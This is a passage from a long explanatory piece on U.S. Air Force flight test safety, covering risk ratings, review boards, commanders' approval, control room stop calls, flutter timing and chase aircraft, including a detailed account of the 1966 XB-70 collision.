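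Organizations define the labels differently. A contractor that calls a mishap "improbable" may not mean that its probability is less than one in a million, and some organizations rate a hazard before taking precautions into account. Even within the Air Force, Arnold's matrix gives a Low rating to risks that the Department of Defense's general standard rates Medium. Demsher therefore warns Edwards reviewers to check another organization's definitions before copying its ratings.

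The best defense of the matrix is that it only has to sort tests into rough groups, because its main purpose is to determine how senior the approving commander must be. The commander also receives the worksheets and the board's reasons, and so doesn't have to decide from a one-word rating alone. The center acknowledges the guesswork by reminding reviewers that their ratings are subjective.

This answers the complaint about false precision fairly well, but it doesn't deal with underrating. The rating affects how closely people examine a test as well as who signs for it. If at least two independent reviewers unanimously agree that a test is NEGLIGIBLE risk, it can skip the full board. A dangerous test that looks routine therefore gets less attention from the people most likely to notice the mistake. When reviewers can't decide between two levels, wrongly choosing the higher one usually does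 less harm, since it mostly causes delay.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A worksheet covers only hazards that someone has thought of. If the team in the example had never considered uneven fuel in the tanks, the jet could still crash even if every other entry were correct. Before the 2011 Gulfstream crash, a hazard was similarly missing from the company's worksheet. Arnold Engineering Development Complex acknowledges this gap by including "unidentified risk" in its definition of residual risk, but an analyst can't plot an unidentified risk on a matrix.

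The main defense is a better search for hazards. The Air Force Test Center directs teams to old safety plans, people who have run similar tests and the hazard analyses from the aircraft's design. Old worksheets are useful because they record what surprised earlier teams, but people can be tempted to copy them. Oxford has his team begin without them, even if it ran a similar test a few weeks earlier. The people who designed the system first brainstorm what could go wrong, and then the team looks at accident reports and its own past work. This takes longer, but it gives the team a chance to notice how the new test differs from the last one.

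AI may make copying even easier. Cloys (2026) reports in *How AI is Accelerating the Flight Test Process* that engineers at the Air Force Test Center now use an AI tool to write first drafts of test documents from reference material they supply. More than 800 people across the Air Force are trying it, and engineers must still review and complete every draft. If teams use it for hazard analyses, it could help them find entries in an archive that nobody has time to read. But a polished draft may discourage them from asking what is missing, so it would be safer to hold the brainstorming session before anyone opens it.

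## Who reviews and who approves a test at Edwards

A test's risk rating determines which commander must approve it. Before that commander decides, one board reviews the plan's technical quality and another reviews its safety. Neither board can approve or forbid a test, but the safety review board chooses the risk rating, and its chair can delay a plan until the team answers the board's questions.

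### Two boards with different questions

The technical review board checks the test method. For the stall test with the new fuel tanks, its members might ask whether the sensors can pick up disturbed air over the tail, or whether engineers can learn anything about a stall at 10,000 feet from one at 30,000. If the plan passes the review, the official in charge signs a memorandum declaring it technically adequate. When the wing only supports another organization's test, the official instead certifies that the test is a reasonable use of the wing's people and equipment.

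The safety review board then looks for dangers in that plan. According to Demsher, safety reviewers assume that the test will achieve its purpose, because that purpose justifies the risk. If the sensors couldn't measure the airflow, stalling the jet wouldn't be worth the risk to the crew, even with a spin parachute.

Asking the questions separately also keeps each meeting on its subject. The 412th Test Wing tells safety reviewers to "refrain from questioning the technical adequacy of the test plan". The drawback is that an objection can concern both technical adequacy and safety, as when an engineer distrusts the team's model of the tail. Safety reviewers may still examine the test method for dangers, and the chair's recommendation on whether to fly gives them a chance to object to the whole test. Demsher considers that recommendation particularly important when a test is technically inadequate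 or its risk is out of proportion to its value.

A team can ask to combine the two boards in one meeting if the test is easy to understand, fairly simple or lower in risk. The safety chair and the official in charge of the technical review must both agree. Demsher suggests a break, such as lunch, between the two halves so the reviewers come to the safety questions fresh. If the meeting won't fit into one working day, the test is generally too complicated for a combined board.

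The wing also typically combines the boards when its commander has ordered an accelerated test, and it always does so for student projects at the Air Force's test pilot school, whatever the risk. An accelerated test still needs all the usual documents and reviews, but it may be complicated, and its reviewers have less time to think between the two discussions.

The Air Force Test Center wants the same reviewers on both boards as far as possible. By the safety meeting, they already know how the test works and why the team chose its method, so they can spend the meeting on hazards. They are also more likely to notice anything the team has changed since the technical review. But people who have just endorsed a method may be slow to see a danger in it. The chair, who comes from a list that the wing's test safety office has approved, can add reviewers if that seems likely.

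### Who counts as independent

The Air Force Test Center excludes anyone with a vested interest in a test's success from reviewing it. It also excludes the project's pilot and engineers, the person responsible for the safety plan, and the official who will approve the test.

A reviewer who meets these conditions can still be quite close to the project. The center prefers reviewers from outside the test unit, especially for MEDIUM and HIGH risk tests, but allows reviewers from inside it. Demsher adds that neither helping to develop the safety plan nor taking part in the test flights disqualifies a reviewer by itself.

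There are practical reasons for this. Few people know how a particular aircraft behaves in a stall, and many of them probably work near the team that is testing it. Demsher encourages teams to show drafts to reviewers early, which can improve the worksheets before the meeting. But a reviewer from the same squadron may later need the team's help, or may not want to embarrass a friend. The center's definition of a vested interest covers money, standing and reputation, but not loyalty.

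The test team can nominate its own reviewers, but the chair must approve them and can require others. Demsher advises against choosing employees of the prime contractor (the company with the main contract for the aircraft) because it has a financial interest in the test.

If a board that includes people from the test unit rates the risk higher than the team proposed, the center also requires the chair to consider whether different reviewers should examine the test. This safeguard makes sense when a test turns out to be too dangerous for a largely in-house review. But reviewers who were too easy on their colleagues would probably accept the team's rating, so the safeguard would not apply.

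The chair has stronger protections than the other members:

- The chair must be a government employee.
- The chair must work full-time in safety or have a formal designation from the chief of safety.
- The organization running the test can't control or influence the chair.
- The chair must have a direct line of communication to the commander.

The direct line matters if a squadron's leaders would rather not pass on bad news. According to Demsher, the wing's test safety staff always count as independent. They are separate from the individual test projects, but their office is part of the wing. When the wing commander approves a test, the chair may therefore be advising the head of the chair's own organization.

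### What the board controls

The board's strongest power is over the risk rating, which the commander can't change. A squadron commander therefore can't keep control of a dangerous test by calling it LOW risk. A commander who is uneasy about a test can pass the decision up a level without changing the rating.

In the stall example, choosing probability level C instead of D would move the decision from a group commander to someone more senior.

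The chair can also delay a test. Reviewers normally get the documents at least three working days before the meeting, and the chair can postpone the meeting if they need more time. During the meeting, the chair can assign action items, which are significant safety questions that the team must research and answer. The chair decides, in consultation with the reviewer concerned, whether each answer is good enough. An open action item may prevent approval of the affected test points.

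This is the closest thing the board has to a veto, but a determined commander could probably override it. Demsher recognizes that an action item may still be unresolved at the commander's approval briefing, and recommends that the person who raised it attend.

Individual reviewers can't block a test by refusing to sign the review form. Their signatures show that they took part in the review, and they must put any disagreement in writing.

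### The commander who signs

Edwards uses the Air Force's normal hierarchy for approvals. A squadron belongs to a group, a group to a wing, and the wing to the test center. The approving commander, or test execution authority, comes from a different level for each risk rating.

| Overall risk | Who approves | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| LOW, including NEGLIGIBLE | Squadron commander | The group commander is informed of LOW risk tests |
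| MEDIUM | Group commander | The wing commander is informed |
| HIGH | Center commander, unless delegated | The wing commander and the center's chief of safety review the package first, and headquarters staff are informed |

The center commander can delegate approval of HIGH risk tests to the wing commander, and did so in an August 2024 memorandum that was still in effect when Demsher wrote the handbook. Under such a delegation, the center commander and the center's chief of safety are only informed. HIGH risk tests then need approval from just one level above that required for MEDIUM risk tests.

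The commander who approves a test belongs to the testing organization's own chain of command. For a LOW risk test, Demsher specifies a commander who "owns the mission" and is responsible for its success. A safety reviewer who fit that description would not meet the center's criterion for independence.

This is deliberate, because the military treats accepting risk as a commander's judgment about whether the benefit is worth the possible harm. Someone responsible only for preventing accidents could always refuse, since not flying prevents a crash. But a commander who needs the data by a certain date may overvalue the benefit. Sending riskier tests to more senior commanders for approval probably helps, because they oversee many projects and have less at stake in any one of them.

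The Air Force Test Center also tries to keep the commander from influencing the board. The person expected to approve a test should normally not attend the safety meeting, because their presence could sway the risk assessment or undermine the chair. A young engineer might well hesitate to call a test HIGH risk in front of the colonel who wants it flown. The commander may attend in extraordinary circumstances, such as when he or she must quickly understand a complex safety problem, but can't take part or vote.

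After the safety review, the commander can ask for an approval briefing, where the team presents the hazards and any disagreement with the board. For MEDIUM risk tests at Edwards, the board's chair or a representative must attend the briefing, along with the project's crew and engineers. The commander can approve the test, approve it with conditions or refuse, and silence never counts as approval. The 412th Test Wing also doesn't let team members approve their own test if they were required to attend its safety meeting, even if their rank would otherwise allow it.

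A team can't easily switch to a more lenient commander later. If new information raises the risk, the commander responsible for the higher risk rating must approve the change. If the team believes the risk has fallen, the commander responsible for the original rating must agree before a more junior commander can take over approval.

### How a disagreement reaches the commander

Suppose two reviewers rate the stall hazard at level D and a third insists on level C. The chair first tries to get them to agree. If they can't, the chair decides the rating and records the disagreement in the board's summary to the commander. The third reviewer should also write a coordination comment explaining why the new tanks make the earlier safe stalls a poor guide.

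The team replies in writing, and the reviewer can add to the comment if the reply isn't convincing. The 412th Test Wing requires the commander to read every comment before approving the test and to rule on any that remain unresolved. If the whole board recommends against a MEDIUM or HIGH risk test, its summary must include the reasons. The commander can still overrule the board, but can't easily deny having known about the objection.

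In 1953, Pete Everest put his warning about the F-100 in writing, but officials preferred a second opinion from pilots who liked the aircraft. Under the Edwards procedure, the same commander would see both the objection and the team's answer, but could still give the objection too little weight.

Two details could keep a concern from getting that far. People whose names aren't on the review form generally need the chair's permission to submit a comment, so a technician depends on the chair taking their worry seriously. And if a reviewer doesn't respond to the team's reply, the wing treats the comment as resolved, so the commander wouldn't be able to tell whether the reviewer was persuaded, busy or tired of arguing.

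Outsiders can't easily tell how often a board's advice stops or changes a test. Most changes probably happen while the safety plan is still a draft, when a reviewer suggests a smaller step or a clearer limit and the team agrees. The center directs its safety offices to keep an archive of lessons learned, which should include the value that safety reviews added. The wing stores its archived test packages on internal Air Force sites. A record of how many tests boards advised against, and what commanders then did, would be better evidence of the boards' influence than the written procedure.

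### When a test surprises the team

Approval covers the test as the team described it. If something happens that casts doubt on whether the team can continue safely, the Air Force Test Center calls it an unexpected test event. The center lists six kinds, though others can qualify. The examples below are invented for the stall test.

| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| Unexpected damage to the aircraft or support equipment | After landing, the crew finds a crack where a tank joins the wing |
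| Exceeding a safety limit | The jet reaches a steeper angle of attack than the test card allows |
| Results that are worse than predicted | The nose rises in the stall, although the engineers expected it to drop |
| A hazard that occurs more often than expected | The jet goes out of control in two of the first five stalls |
| A precaution that fails to prevent the hazard | The test conductor calls for recovery on time, but the jet still goes out of control |
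| A hazard whose cause the team doesn't fully understand | One wing drops, although both tanks hold the same amount of fuel |

A spin parachute opening by itself is an unexpected test event, but a false alarm isn't. If a badly calibrated sensor shows that the jet exceeded a limit when it didn't, Demsher suggests recording the problem as a lesson.

The team must put the test on hold even if it only suspects such an event. The safety officer who confirms or rejects the event must be independent of the project but can come from the same unit. If the officer confirms it, the team notifies the safety board's members, the wing's test safety office and, through the chain of command, the commander. Separately, the team must normally enter the event in the wing's log within one working day.

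At this stage, other test points can continue only if the officer and the team agree that they are unrelated to the event, so the officer can keep the whole test on hold by disagreeing. This is one of the few places in the Edwards process where someone without a stake in the test can halt it, at least until a commander steps in. But the officer usually depends on the team to report the event, and an engineer who explains away a strange reading may never do so.

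Only the approving commander or someone more senior can lift the hold. Before that, the team must amend the safety plan, and independent reviewers must examine the amendment. The reviewers include at least a chair and someone with experience operating similar tests, and preferably they are the same people who reviewed the original plan. The chair can also call back the full board.

The center accepts a hypothesis about what caused the event and doesn't require the team to prove it. Sometimes engineers can find the cause only by flying again, under tighter limits. But this means a crew may return to the same conditions before anyone knows for certain what went wrong.

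### The program manager and the test commander

The program manager runs the aircraft's development from the program office, and the test commander decides whether to accept the risk of a particular test. The program manager must provide a safety release for the aircraft or equipment before any test that involves people. The program manager could presumably stop the test by withholding the release, but even with the release, the commander would still have to approve the test.

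The program office can also narrow what the test commander decides. Demsher gives the example of a contractor that expands the envelope of its own aircraft, with its own crew, in airspace that the center doesn't own. Some of the center's engineers help monitor the safety measurements from the control room, where a mistake could contribute to a crash. If the program office makes the contractor responsible for the risk to the aircraft, the test commander decides only which test points the center's engineers may join. If the commander keeps them out of one, the contractor can still fly it and bear "100 percent of the risk".

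Something similar can happen when a contractor tests its aircraft over the center's own range. If the wing isn't responsible for damage to the aircraft, the wing's safety board may look mainly at whether the aircraft could hit the public or the center's people or property. The technical specialists who usually review envelope expansion don't have to be on that board. So a test can go through safety review at Edwards without the board judging whether the aircraft is likely to survive.

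When the center does run the test, separating the test commander and the test unit from the program manager's office makes it harder for the program to hide a poor result. The unit can do its job well by showing that an aircraft handles badly, but for the program manager that result may mean a redesign, a delay and difficult discussions about funding.

The separation does less to prevent a dangerous flight, because the program manager and the test commander usually both want the test to happen. The program manager needs the data to continue developing the aircraft, and the test commander's unit exists to provide it. Both also serve an Air Force that wants the aircraft, and a senior leader in a hurry could pressure both at once. If the two agree that the risk is worth taking, the center doesn't require a signature from anyone outside the Air Force.

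## Control rooms, test conductors and the call to stop a test

An engineer in the control room may have only a few seconds to think about a problem, such as a weak tail, that a safety reviewer can consider for days. Some hazards develop too fast for any call from the ground to help.

### Who watches what

During the safety review, the team and its reviewers settle how much live monitoring a test needs. They also identify the measurements that are critical to safety, and Edwards Air Force Base requires the control room to watch these continuously. The engineers who know each discipline decide what to put on the screens. For the flutter test in the first section, the seats might look like this:

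| Person | Watches |
|---|---|
| Structures engineer | Vibration of the wings and tail |
| Flying qualities engineer | Angle of attack and control movements |
| Propulsion engineer | Engine temperatures and pressures |
| Instrumentation engineer | Whether the sensors and the data link are working |
| Test conductor | Speed, altitude and a few chosen measurements, while talking to the pilot |
| Test director | The room as a whole, with a direct line to the pilot for emergencies |

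On a simple test, one person may be both conductor and director. Screens can help people monitor a test. SpaceNews described a display at NASA's Dryden center (now Armstrong) that turned red if two jets being tested in close formation left the safe range.

Edwards also limits fatigue. The people watching safety measurements normally work no more than 12 hours. A commander can extend this to 14 hours if only one person is watching a set of measurements, and to 18 if at least two are.

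### From one test point to the next

If the safety plan calls for a gradual build-up, the pilot needs clearance for each step. The conductor announces the next test point, say 420 knots, and the pilot reports when the jet is steady at that speed. The conductor checks that the engineers are ready and clears the maneuver. The pilot then waits while the engineers study the vibration and each recommends repeating the point or moving on. The Society of Flight Test Engineers' *Telemetry Control Room and Radio Communications* suggests using a thumbs-up for this, because everyone can signal at once without talking.

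According to the USAF Test Pilot School's *Flight Test Brevity Codes*, a crew that waits too long in silence for clearance, burning fuel, may start the maneuver without it. The conductor has then lost control of the test, even if nothing dangerous has happened. The school therefore advises saying "standby" while the engineers think.

A pilot who holds down the transmit button through a whole countdown prevents anyone else from breaking in. The MFTC's *Standard Calls for Flight Test Crews*, a voluntary standard from a flight test industry group, therefore has the speaker count "3, 2", release the button for as long as "1" would take, and then say "mark". The gap gives someone a last chance to stop the maneuver.

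### The stop calls

Three calls are common, but organizations define them differently. The 53rd Wing's *Complex Test Mission Preparation and Control* (2021, amended March 2026) covers Air Force tests of aircraft and weapons under realistic conditions. Its definitions are close to those at Edwards, but the Society of Flight Test Engineers uses two of the words quite differently.

| Call | Edwards Air Force Base | 53rd Wing | Society of Flight Test Engineers |
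|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate | Stop, because continuing won't give the desired result | Stop the maneuver; less urgent than the other calls | Destroy or disable the vehicle |
| Abort | The aircraft is going to exceed a planned limit; start the planned recovery immediately | Urgent; stop maneuvering and make all weapons safe | Emergency; return to safe flight as soon as possible |
| Knock-it-off | Danger is developing; all aircraft stop maneuvering, return to safe flight and keep clear of each other | Stop maneuvering for safety; normally only aircrew make this call | Stop the test by normal means; safety is not at risk |

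An engineer who moved from Edwards to a company using the society's terms could therefore say "knock it off" in an emergency and get an unhurried response. "Terminate" is worse, because some drones and missiles carry a system for destroying them in flight, and the word could be taken as an order to use it. Edwards bans using the word to stop a maneuver in drone and weapons tests. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Multiservice Codes Applicable to Flight Test* defines "terminate" in a test as whatever the team briefed it to mean.

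The MFTC prefers "abort" to "knock it off" because it is shorter and easier to say three times quickly.

The pilot is expected to obey an abort call before hearing the reason for it. The person who made the call explains it after each aircraft has acknowledged. But the pilot in command still has the final say on the safety of the aircraft, and could presumably delay a recovery that would put the jet in the path of the chase aircraft.

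### Can a junior engineer stop a test?

An engineer assigned to watch a safety measurement, however junior, can stop a test point without permission. The Air Force Test Center's *Test Control Personnel Training and Evaluation* (2018) grants this authority. The instruction applies to Edwards, and the center certified it as current in 2022.

The local rule at Edwards is less clear. Anyone other than the pilot, conductor and director "may recommend termination", but the rule also allows members of the test team to direct the crew to stop and recover when safety of flight requires it. The rule probably means that engineers can recommend a stop when the data look poor and order one when the aircraft is in danger. A new engineer who had read only the sentence about recommending might well hesitate to order a stop.

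At the 53rd Wing, anyone in the aircrew or control room may recommend ending a test point, and anyone may abort the test if safety of flight is a concern.

The Society of Flight Test Engineers expects the radio operator, usually the test conductor, to relay a call to stop from an engineer who has no radio. For some tests, the team lets another person call an abort directly, and seats that person within reach of a microphone. The team has to agree on this before the flight if it wants an engineer to be able to stop the test when a hazard develops quickly.

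Rank can also make it harder to stop a test. The 53rd Wing normally admits to the control room only people who have a job in the test and attended the briefing, but where there is no separate viewing area, the test director can let in colonels and more senior officers. An engineer who stops an expensive test over a flickering signal may then have to explain the decision to them.

The engineer who stops a test can't keep it stopped, because the test director makes the final decision among the available options. If the director decides that an abort was a false alarm, flying could resume within minutes, even if the engineer who called it objects. But if an unexpected test event is suspected, a formal hold follows that the director can't lift. The 53rd Wing forbids further testing after a safety-related event until someone has investigated it and taken adequate steps to prevent a repeat, but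 it doesn't specify who decides whether those conditions have been met.

### Why teams write the limits down first

A written limit spares the engineer an argument, and it was set when nobody was short of fuel or one test point away from finishing.

Edwards test cards separate the range that gives good data from the limit that protects the aircraft. For example, the target might be 430 knots, with a tolerance of 5 knots either way and an abort limit of 440. At 436 knots, the pilot tries again because the data are unusable, but at 440 the pilot starts the recovery.

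During the flight, the team can change a card only in minor ways. For example, the conductor may move a test point up 5,000 feet to avoid clouds if the new altitude is within the approved plans and doesn't affect flight safety. Under the company procedures in the Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *Experimental and Engineering Test Operations*, a crew may fly a maneuver it didn't brief if the pilot and conductor agree, but only inside the part of the envelope already cleared. At the 53rd Wing's final card review, a day or two before the flight, the test director can delete or repeat test runs, but adding one requires going through the whole approval process again.

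If a limit is ambiguous, the team is back to arguing about whether to stop. Suppose the card requires an abort at an angle of attack of 14 degrees but doesn't specify which of two sensors to use, and one reads 13 while the other reads 15. Or suppose the needle touches 14 for only a tenth of a second. Edwards requires the flight or test to end if the pilot or test director thinks an unexpected event has compromised safety, so the decision depends on their judgment when they have the least time to use it. It is safer to use the worse reading and stop, but the team needs to agree on that in the briefing.

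A limit that nobody is watching is more dangerous because everyone may assume that someone else is watching it. The Air Force Test Center makes unit commanders responsible for assigning every safety-critical duty to a qualified person. Edwards also requires the team to stop if it can no longer monitor any safety measurement named in the safety plan. This rule works well when a sensor fails, since a blank trace is easy to notice. It helps less when a station is unstaffed or an engineer is covering two screens, and it doesn't apply to a measurement that the safety plan never identified as important.

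### How long a stop takes

Suppose the tail begins to flutter. All the times in this table are assumed.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| The measurement reaches the engineer's screen | 0.5 seconds |
| The engineer recognizes the problem | 1.0 second |
| The engineer tells the conductor | 1.0 second |
| The conductor calls "abort, abort, abort" | 1.0 second |
| The pilot starts the recovery | 0.5 seconds |
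| Total | 4.0 seconds |

If the engineer can call the pilot directly, the total falls to 3 seconds. A discussion in the control room would add far more time. In SETP's *Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2*, a speaker describes engineers discussing where the aircraft could divert before they call the pilot. That is a good way to handle a problem at the airfield, but it would be too slow for flutter.

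Whether 4 seconds is fast enough depends on how quickly the vibration grows. In a hypothetical case, the tail shakes 10 times a second and breaks when the shaking is five times as large as when an engineer could first notice the growth. If each shake is 2 percent larger than the last, the tail breaks after about 81 shakes (ln 5 / ln 1.02), or 8 seconds, so the pilot has about 4 seconds left to slow the jet. If each shake is 10 percent larger, the tail breaks after 17 shakes, or 1.7 seconds, when the engineer has only just begun to speak.

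For the faster kind of flutter, a call from the ground to stop is useful only before the pilot flies the test point. Engineers can look at the damping, a measure of how quickly the shaking dies away after each tap on the controls. Suppose it was 5.5 percent at 410 knots, 4 percent at 420 and 2.5 percent at 430, and the test card sets a minimum of 2 percent. The jet is still within limits, but damping has fallen by 1.5 points at each step. At that rate, it would probably be about 1 percent at 440 knots and zero near 447, where the shaking would no longer die away. Edwards requires the team to stop if, based on the data, the aircraft may exceed a limit on the next test point, so the conductor shouldn't clear the pilot to 440. Damping can also fall more suddenly than this straight-line estimate, which is a reason to take smaller speed steps as it drops.

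The control room can do more during the flight when a hazard develops more slowly. A gradually overheating engine, a growing fuel imbalance and a drift toward the edge of the test range all develop over tens of seconds or minutes, so engineers can usually deal with them by radio.

The U.S. Air Force sets time limits for one hazard, a dive toward the ground. Its *Flight Test Operations Procedures* (2022) defines the time safety margin as the number of seconds between the worst condition the aircraft is likely to reach in the maneuver and the point at which it can no longer recover. The margin determines who must be ready to call for the recovery.

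| Time safety margin | Who calls for recovery | Usual risk level with precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds or more | The pilot | Low |
| 2.5 to 4 seconds | The pilot and one backup | Low to medium |
| 1.5 to 2.5 seconds | The pilot and two backups, at least one of them outside the aircraft | Medium to high |
| Less than 1.5 seconds | As above, and the aircraft must have a display that counts down to the recovery | High |

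The person backing up the countdown display can be a safety crewmember on board, the chase crew or someone in the control room. The Air Force doesn't let teams count this backup as a precaution when the margin is under 1.5 seconds.

These limits are shorter than the 4 seconds assumed for flutter because the backup caller in a dive is waiting for a known altitude and doesn't have to recognize a surprise or consult anyone. Without those two steps, the assumed total is 2 seconds, close to the Air Force's cutoff. A jet in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots loses about 380 feet of altitude per second. If the dive is getting steeper, a one-second delay uses up more than one second of margin.

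### Evidence that the calls work

Published cases in which a call from a control room clearly saved an aircraft are surprisingly hard to find. Such calls have probably saved some, but a successful call may be mentioned only in the debriefing or an internal log. Even when a stop is well recorded, we can't be sure whether the pilot would have recovered without it. Failures are easier to find. The X-31 crashed in 1995 and the Gulfstream G650 in 2011, both while engineers on the ground were watching live data.

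No public data seem to exist on how often control rooms stop tests for safety, or how often someone considers calling a stop but says nothing. Data on the second would be especially hard to collect, because a team would have to ask at every debriefing and people would have to answer honestly.

The best available evidence that people withhold calls is indirect. The USAF Test Pilot School lists silence as a typical error for about half of the radio terms it teaches, including the warning that a measurement is about to exceed its limit. This suggests instructors have seen the problem often enough to plan for it, but doesn't show how often it happens. For urgent stop calls, the school teaches that "it's better to say the wrong thing than to say nothing", and has teams practice the calls in the briefing and over the radio before the test begins.

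## Chase aircraft and the 1966 XB-70 collision

A chase pilot can spot problems that the control room can't, but has to fly near the test aircraft, which adds the risk of a collision. On June 8, 1966, a NASA pilot on what his superiors believed was a chase flight collided with the XB-70, a huge experimental bomber, and two men died.

### What a chase pilot does

Besides inspecting the test aircraft and watching for traffic, chase pilots take over some of the test pilot's routine work. For NASA's X-59, a supersonic research jet that first flew in October 2025, they monitor the local weather and help with messages to air traffic control so that the test pilot can concentrate on the test. Some of NASA's chase jets also send live video to engineers on the ground.

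The chase aircraft can also provide backup instrument readings. On the X-59's first flight, the chase pilot moved to within a wingspan of the aircraft so that the team could compare the airspeed and altitude readings in the two cockpits. If the test aircraft's airspeed indicator fails, the chase pilot can radio the speed to the test pilot until landing. After an ejection, the chase pilot can circle overhead and direct rescuers to the crew.

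During a test flight in California in May 1996, the main rotor of an MD-600N helicopter cut off the tail boom. The chase crew reported the contact, and the pilot managed a partly controlled landing with the power off. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents* doesn't indicate whether the pilot needed the chase crew's report to know what had happened.

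The XP6M SeaMaster, a Navy flying boat, had no chase aircraft when it broke up over Chesapeake Bay in December 1955, killing all four people on board. According to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents 3*, the team had planned to use one but flew without it after one Navy chase aircraft had a maintenance problem, another wasn't ready, and an Air Force one had run out of fuel.

A chase pilot probably couldn't have saved the aircraft, but might have told investigators a good deal as a trained witness flying alongside. Investigators suspected that the horizontal tail had moved by itself, and they calculated that 2 degrees of movement would have been enough to cause the breakup. But they never established the exact cause, and the only data they recovered from the aircraft was a single film frame from about two minutes before the breakup.

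### Can a chase pilot end the test?

The written rules are vague about whether a chase pilot can stop a test. The Edwards rule lets members of the test team order a stop for safety of flight, and presumably that includes a chase pilot who sees a fire. The FAA's rule is clearer because it applies to any flight crewmember.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Chase Aircraft and Helicopter Usage Criteria During RDT&E*, an undated company procedure, covers what the chase pilot should watch for and report. It does not explicitly give the chase pilot the power to stop the test.

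Whether the chase pilot has the authority to stop a test probably matters little when the danger is obvious. A test pilot who hears "you're on fire" is likely to act on the warning regardless. The authority matters more when the sign is doubtful, such as a thin trail of vapor, and the test conductor wants to finish the test point. A chase pilot without it may then have to persuade the conductor. If the test card makes a chase aircraft a go/no-go criterion, the chase pilot can also end the test by leaving.

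### The formation on June 8, 1966

The XB-70 bomber was 189 feet long and could fly at three times the speed of sound. The government had dropped its plans to buy a fleet, and the Air Force and NASA were using the prototypes for research that could help designers of a supersonic airliner. Joe Walker, NASA's chief research pilot, was due to fly the second prototype. He had flown chase on its tests to get to know it, usually in an F-104, a small single-engine jet.

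General Electric wanted publicity photographs of the XB-70 in formation with other aircraft that used the company's engines. Merlin and colleagues, who draw on the official accident report, describe a loose V with the XB-70 in front. Walker's F-104 flew just off the bomber's right wing, with an F-5 farther out. A Navy F-4 and an Air Force T-38 flew on the left. The photographers flew in a Learjet, usually about 600 feet behind.

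At the briefing the day before, nobody specified how far apart the aircraft should fly or named a commander for the formation. Colonel Joseph Cotton, the XB-70's test director, rode in the back of the T-38 and considered himself in charge. Al White, who would fly the XB-70, did not attend the briefing, and the Navy pilot was briefed only by telephone.

The aircraft formed up after the XB-70 had finished the day's tests. Clouds had forced them to move to a different area and altitude. The Learjet didn't have the radio the military aircraft used, so a controller on the ground relayed its messages.

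When the photographers' 30 minutes were up, John Fritz, General Electric's chief test pilot, who was flying the F-5, suggested that they had probably got what they expected. The photographers asked for 15 more minutes, and the pilots checked that they had enough fuel and stayed. At one point Walker told Cotton, "I need another set of hands here, Joe." He may have been joking, but the workload was real, and the pilots continued to fly in formation.

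Shortly before the session was due to end, controllers reported that a B-58 bomber would pass 5,000 feet overhead. Several pilots answered that they could see its trail, but Walker did not answer. Then the tail of his F-104 touched the underside of the XB-70's right wingtip. The F-104 pitched up through the wingtip, rolled over the bomber and sheared off both its vertical tails. Walker died instantly.

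The XB-70 flew straight and level for another 16 seconds. Cotton could see that the tails had gone, but he could not tell whether the aircraft would keep flying without them. He told its crew that the tails had gone, then added, "Now you're looking good." The bomber rolled to the right and began to spiral down, and Cotton and others called for the crew to eject.

White's arm got caught in the doors of his escape capsule, but he ejected and survived. His copilot, Major Carl Cross, was new to the XB-70. Cross's seat apparently failed to retract into its capsule, and he died when the aircraft hit the ground. Merlin, in *Lessons of History*, puts the cost of the two aircraft at about $220 million.

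### Did the wake pull Walker in?

The accident board attributed the F-104's approach to the bomber to an "inadvertent movement" of the F-104. It concluded that the wingtip vortex, the spinning air that comes off the end of a wing, contributed only after the F-104's tail was so close that a collision was imminent. A caption to a photograph of the accident, NASA's *June 8, 1966*, gives a different and common explanation, that wingtip vortices caught the F-104 and it then hit the bomber.

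Walker had no good visual reference for judging his distance from the bomber. According to the Air Force's summary of the investigation, as reported by the Super Sabre Society, he could have seen the wing only by looking back uncomfortably over his left shoulder. He probably kept his position by watching the fuselage ahead of the wing. A slow drift toward the wingtip would have been very hard to notice.

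The investigators thought it most likely that something had distracted Walker, perhaps the search for the B-58. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is the absence of a radio call from him. The wake may also have added to his workload before the last moment, even if it didn't pull him in. A caption in the book by Merlin and colleagues describes the airflow around the XB-70's wing as so strong and uneven that a smaller aircraft would have had trouble keeping a safe distance.

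The dispute makes little practical difference to anyone planning a formation, because more distance between the aircraft would have reduced the danger from both the drift and the wake.

### How the flight was approved

Fritz first took the idea to North American Aviation, which built the XB-70. An official there refused because the test schedule was tight. Fritz and Cotton then lobbied to take the photographs right after a planned test, and the company gave in. Cotton's immediate superior, Colonel Albert Cate, also approved. Nobody asked higher headquarters, although standard procedure required it.

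The other aircraft joined the formation with little scrutiny. The Navy approved its F-4's flight as routine training in support of what it assumed was an approved Air Force mission. Fritz's own flight was officially meant to test engine restarts in the air, which he never did. Walker had the authority to schedule his F-104 as a chase aircraft, and his superiors at NASA didn't know about the photographs. Each aircraft had an ordinary reason to fly, so an official reviewing one of them had no cause to ask about the formation.

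Two more people could have intervened. Colonel James Smith, the head of public affairs at Edwards, learned of the formation shortly before the flight and did not object once he knew that Cate had approved it. John McCollom, the XB-70 program director, heard the plan at the briefing and had the power to cancel it, but said nothing against it.

The Air Force removed Cate from his post and gave Cotton, Smith and McCollom written reprimands. That August, Air Force Secretary Harold Brown wrote that any one of the four could have prevented the photographic flight. He believed they had acted "in ignorance of prescribed procedures" and promised to simplify and clarify the regulations.

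A fourth officer at Edwards, the media relations chief Bill Campbell, also went before the disciplinary board, which cleared him. *The Crash of the XB-70 Valkyrie*, a page on an aviation history site, reports his view that the Air Force needed someone to blame. Campbell is not a neutral witness, but he usefully points out that the rule the officers were accused of breaking required the Air Force Secretary's information office to approve pictures of possible national interest.

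That was a check on publicity. The office might have asked whether the pictures were worth the trouble, but it was less likely to ask how far Walker would be from the wingtip. Merlin and colleagues believe that a request through the proper channels would almost certainly have failed. When Campbell's lawyer asked the general in charge of information what he would have done, the general said only that he would have complied with the regulations.

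North American's official came closest to stopping the flight, but the company dropped its refusal when Cotton and Fritz pressed it again. The refusal was based on the schedule, so once the photographs no longer interfered with testing, the company had no stated reason to hold out.

### Other accidents involving chase aircraft

No complete count of chase accidents seems to be available. The Flight Test Safety Committee's accident table includes at least four fatal ones from 1994 to 2001, in which 18 people died.

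| Date | Aircraft | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9, 1994 | Tu-134 and Tu-22, Russia | The Tu-134, flying photo chase, collided with the Tu-22 bomber; cause not given | 8 |
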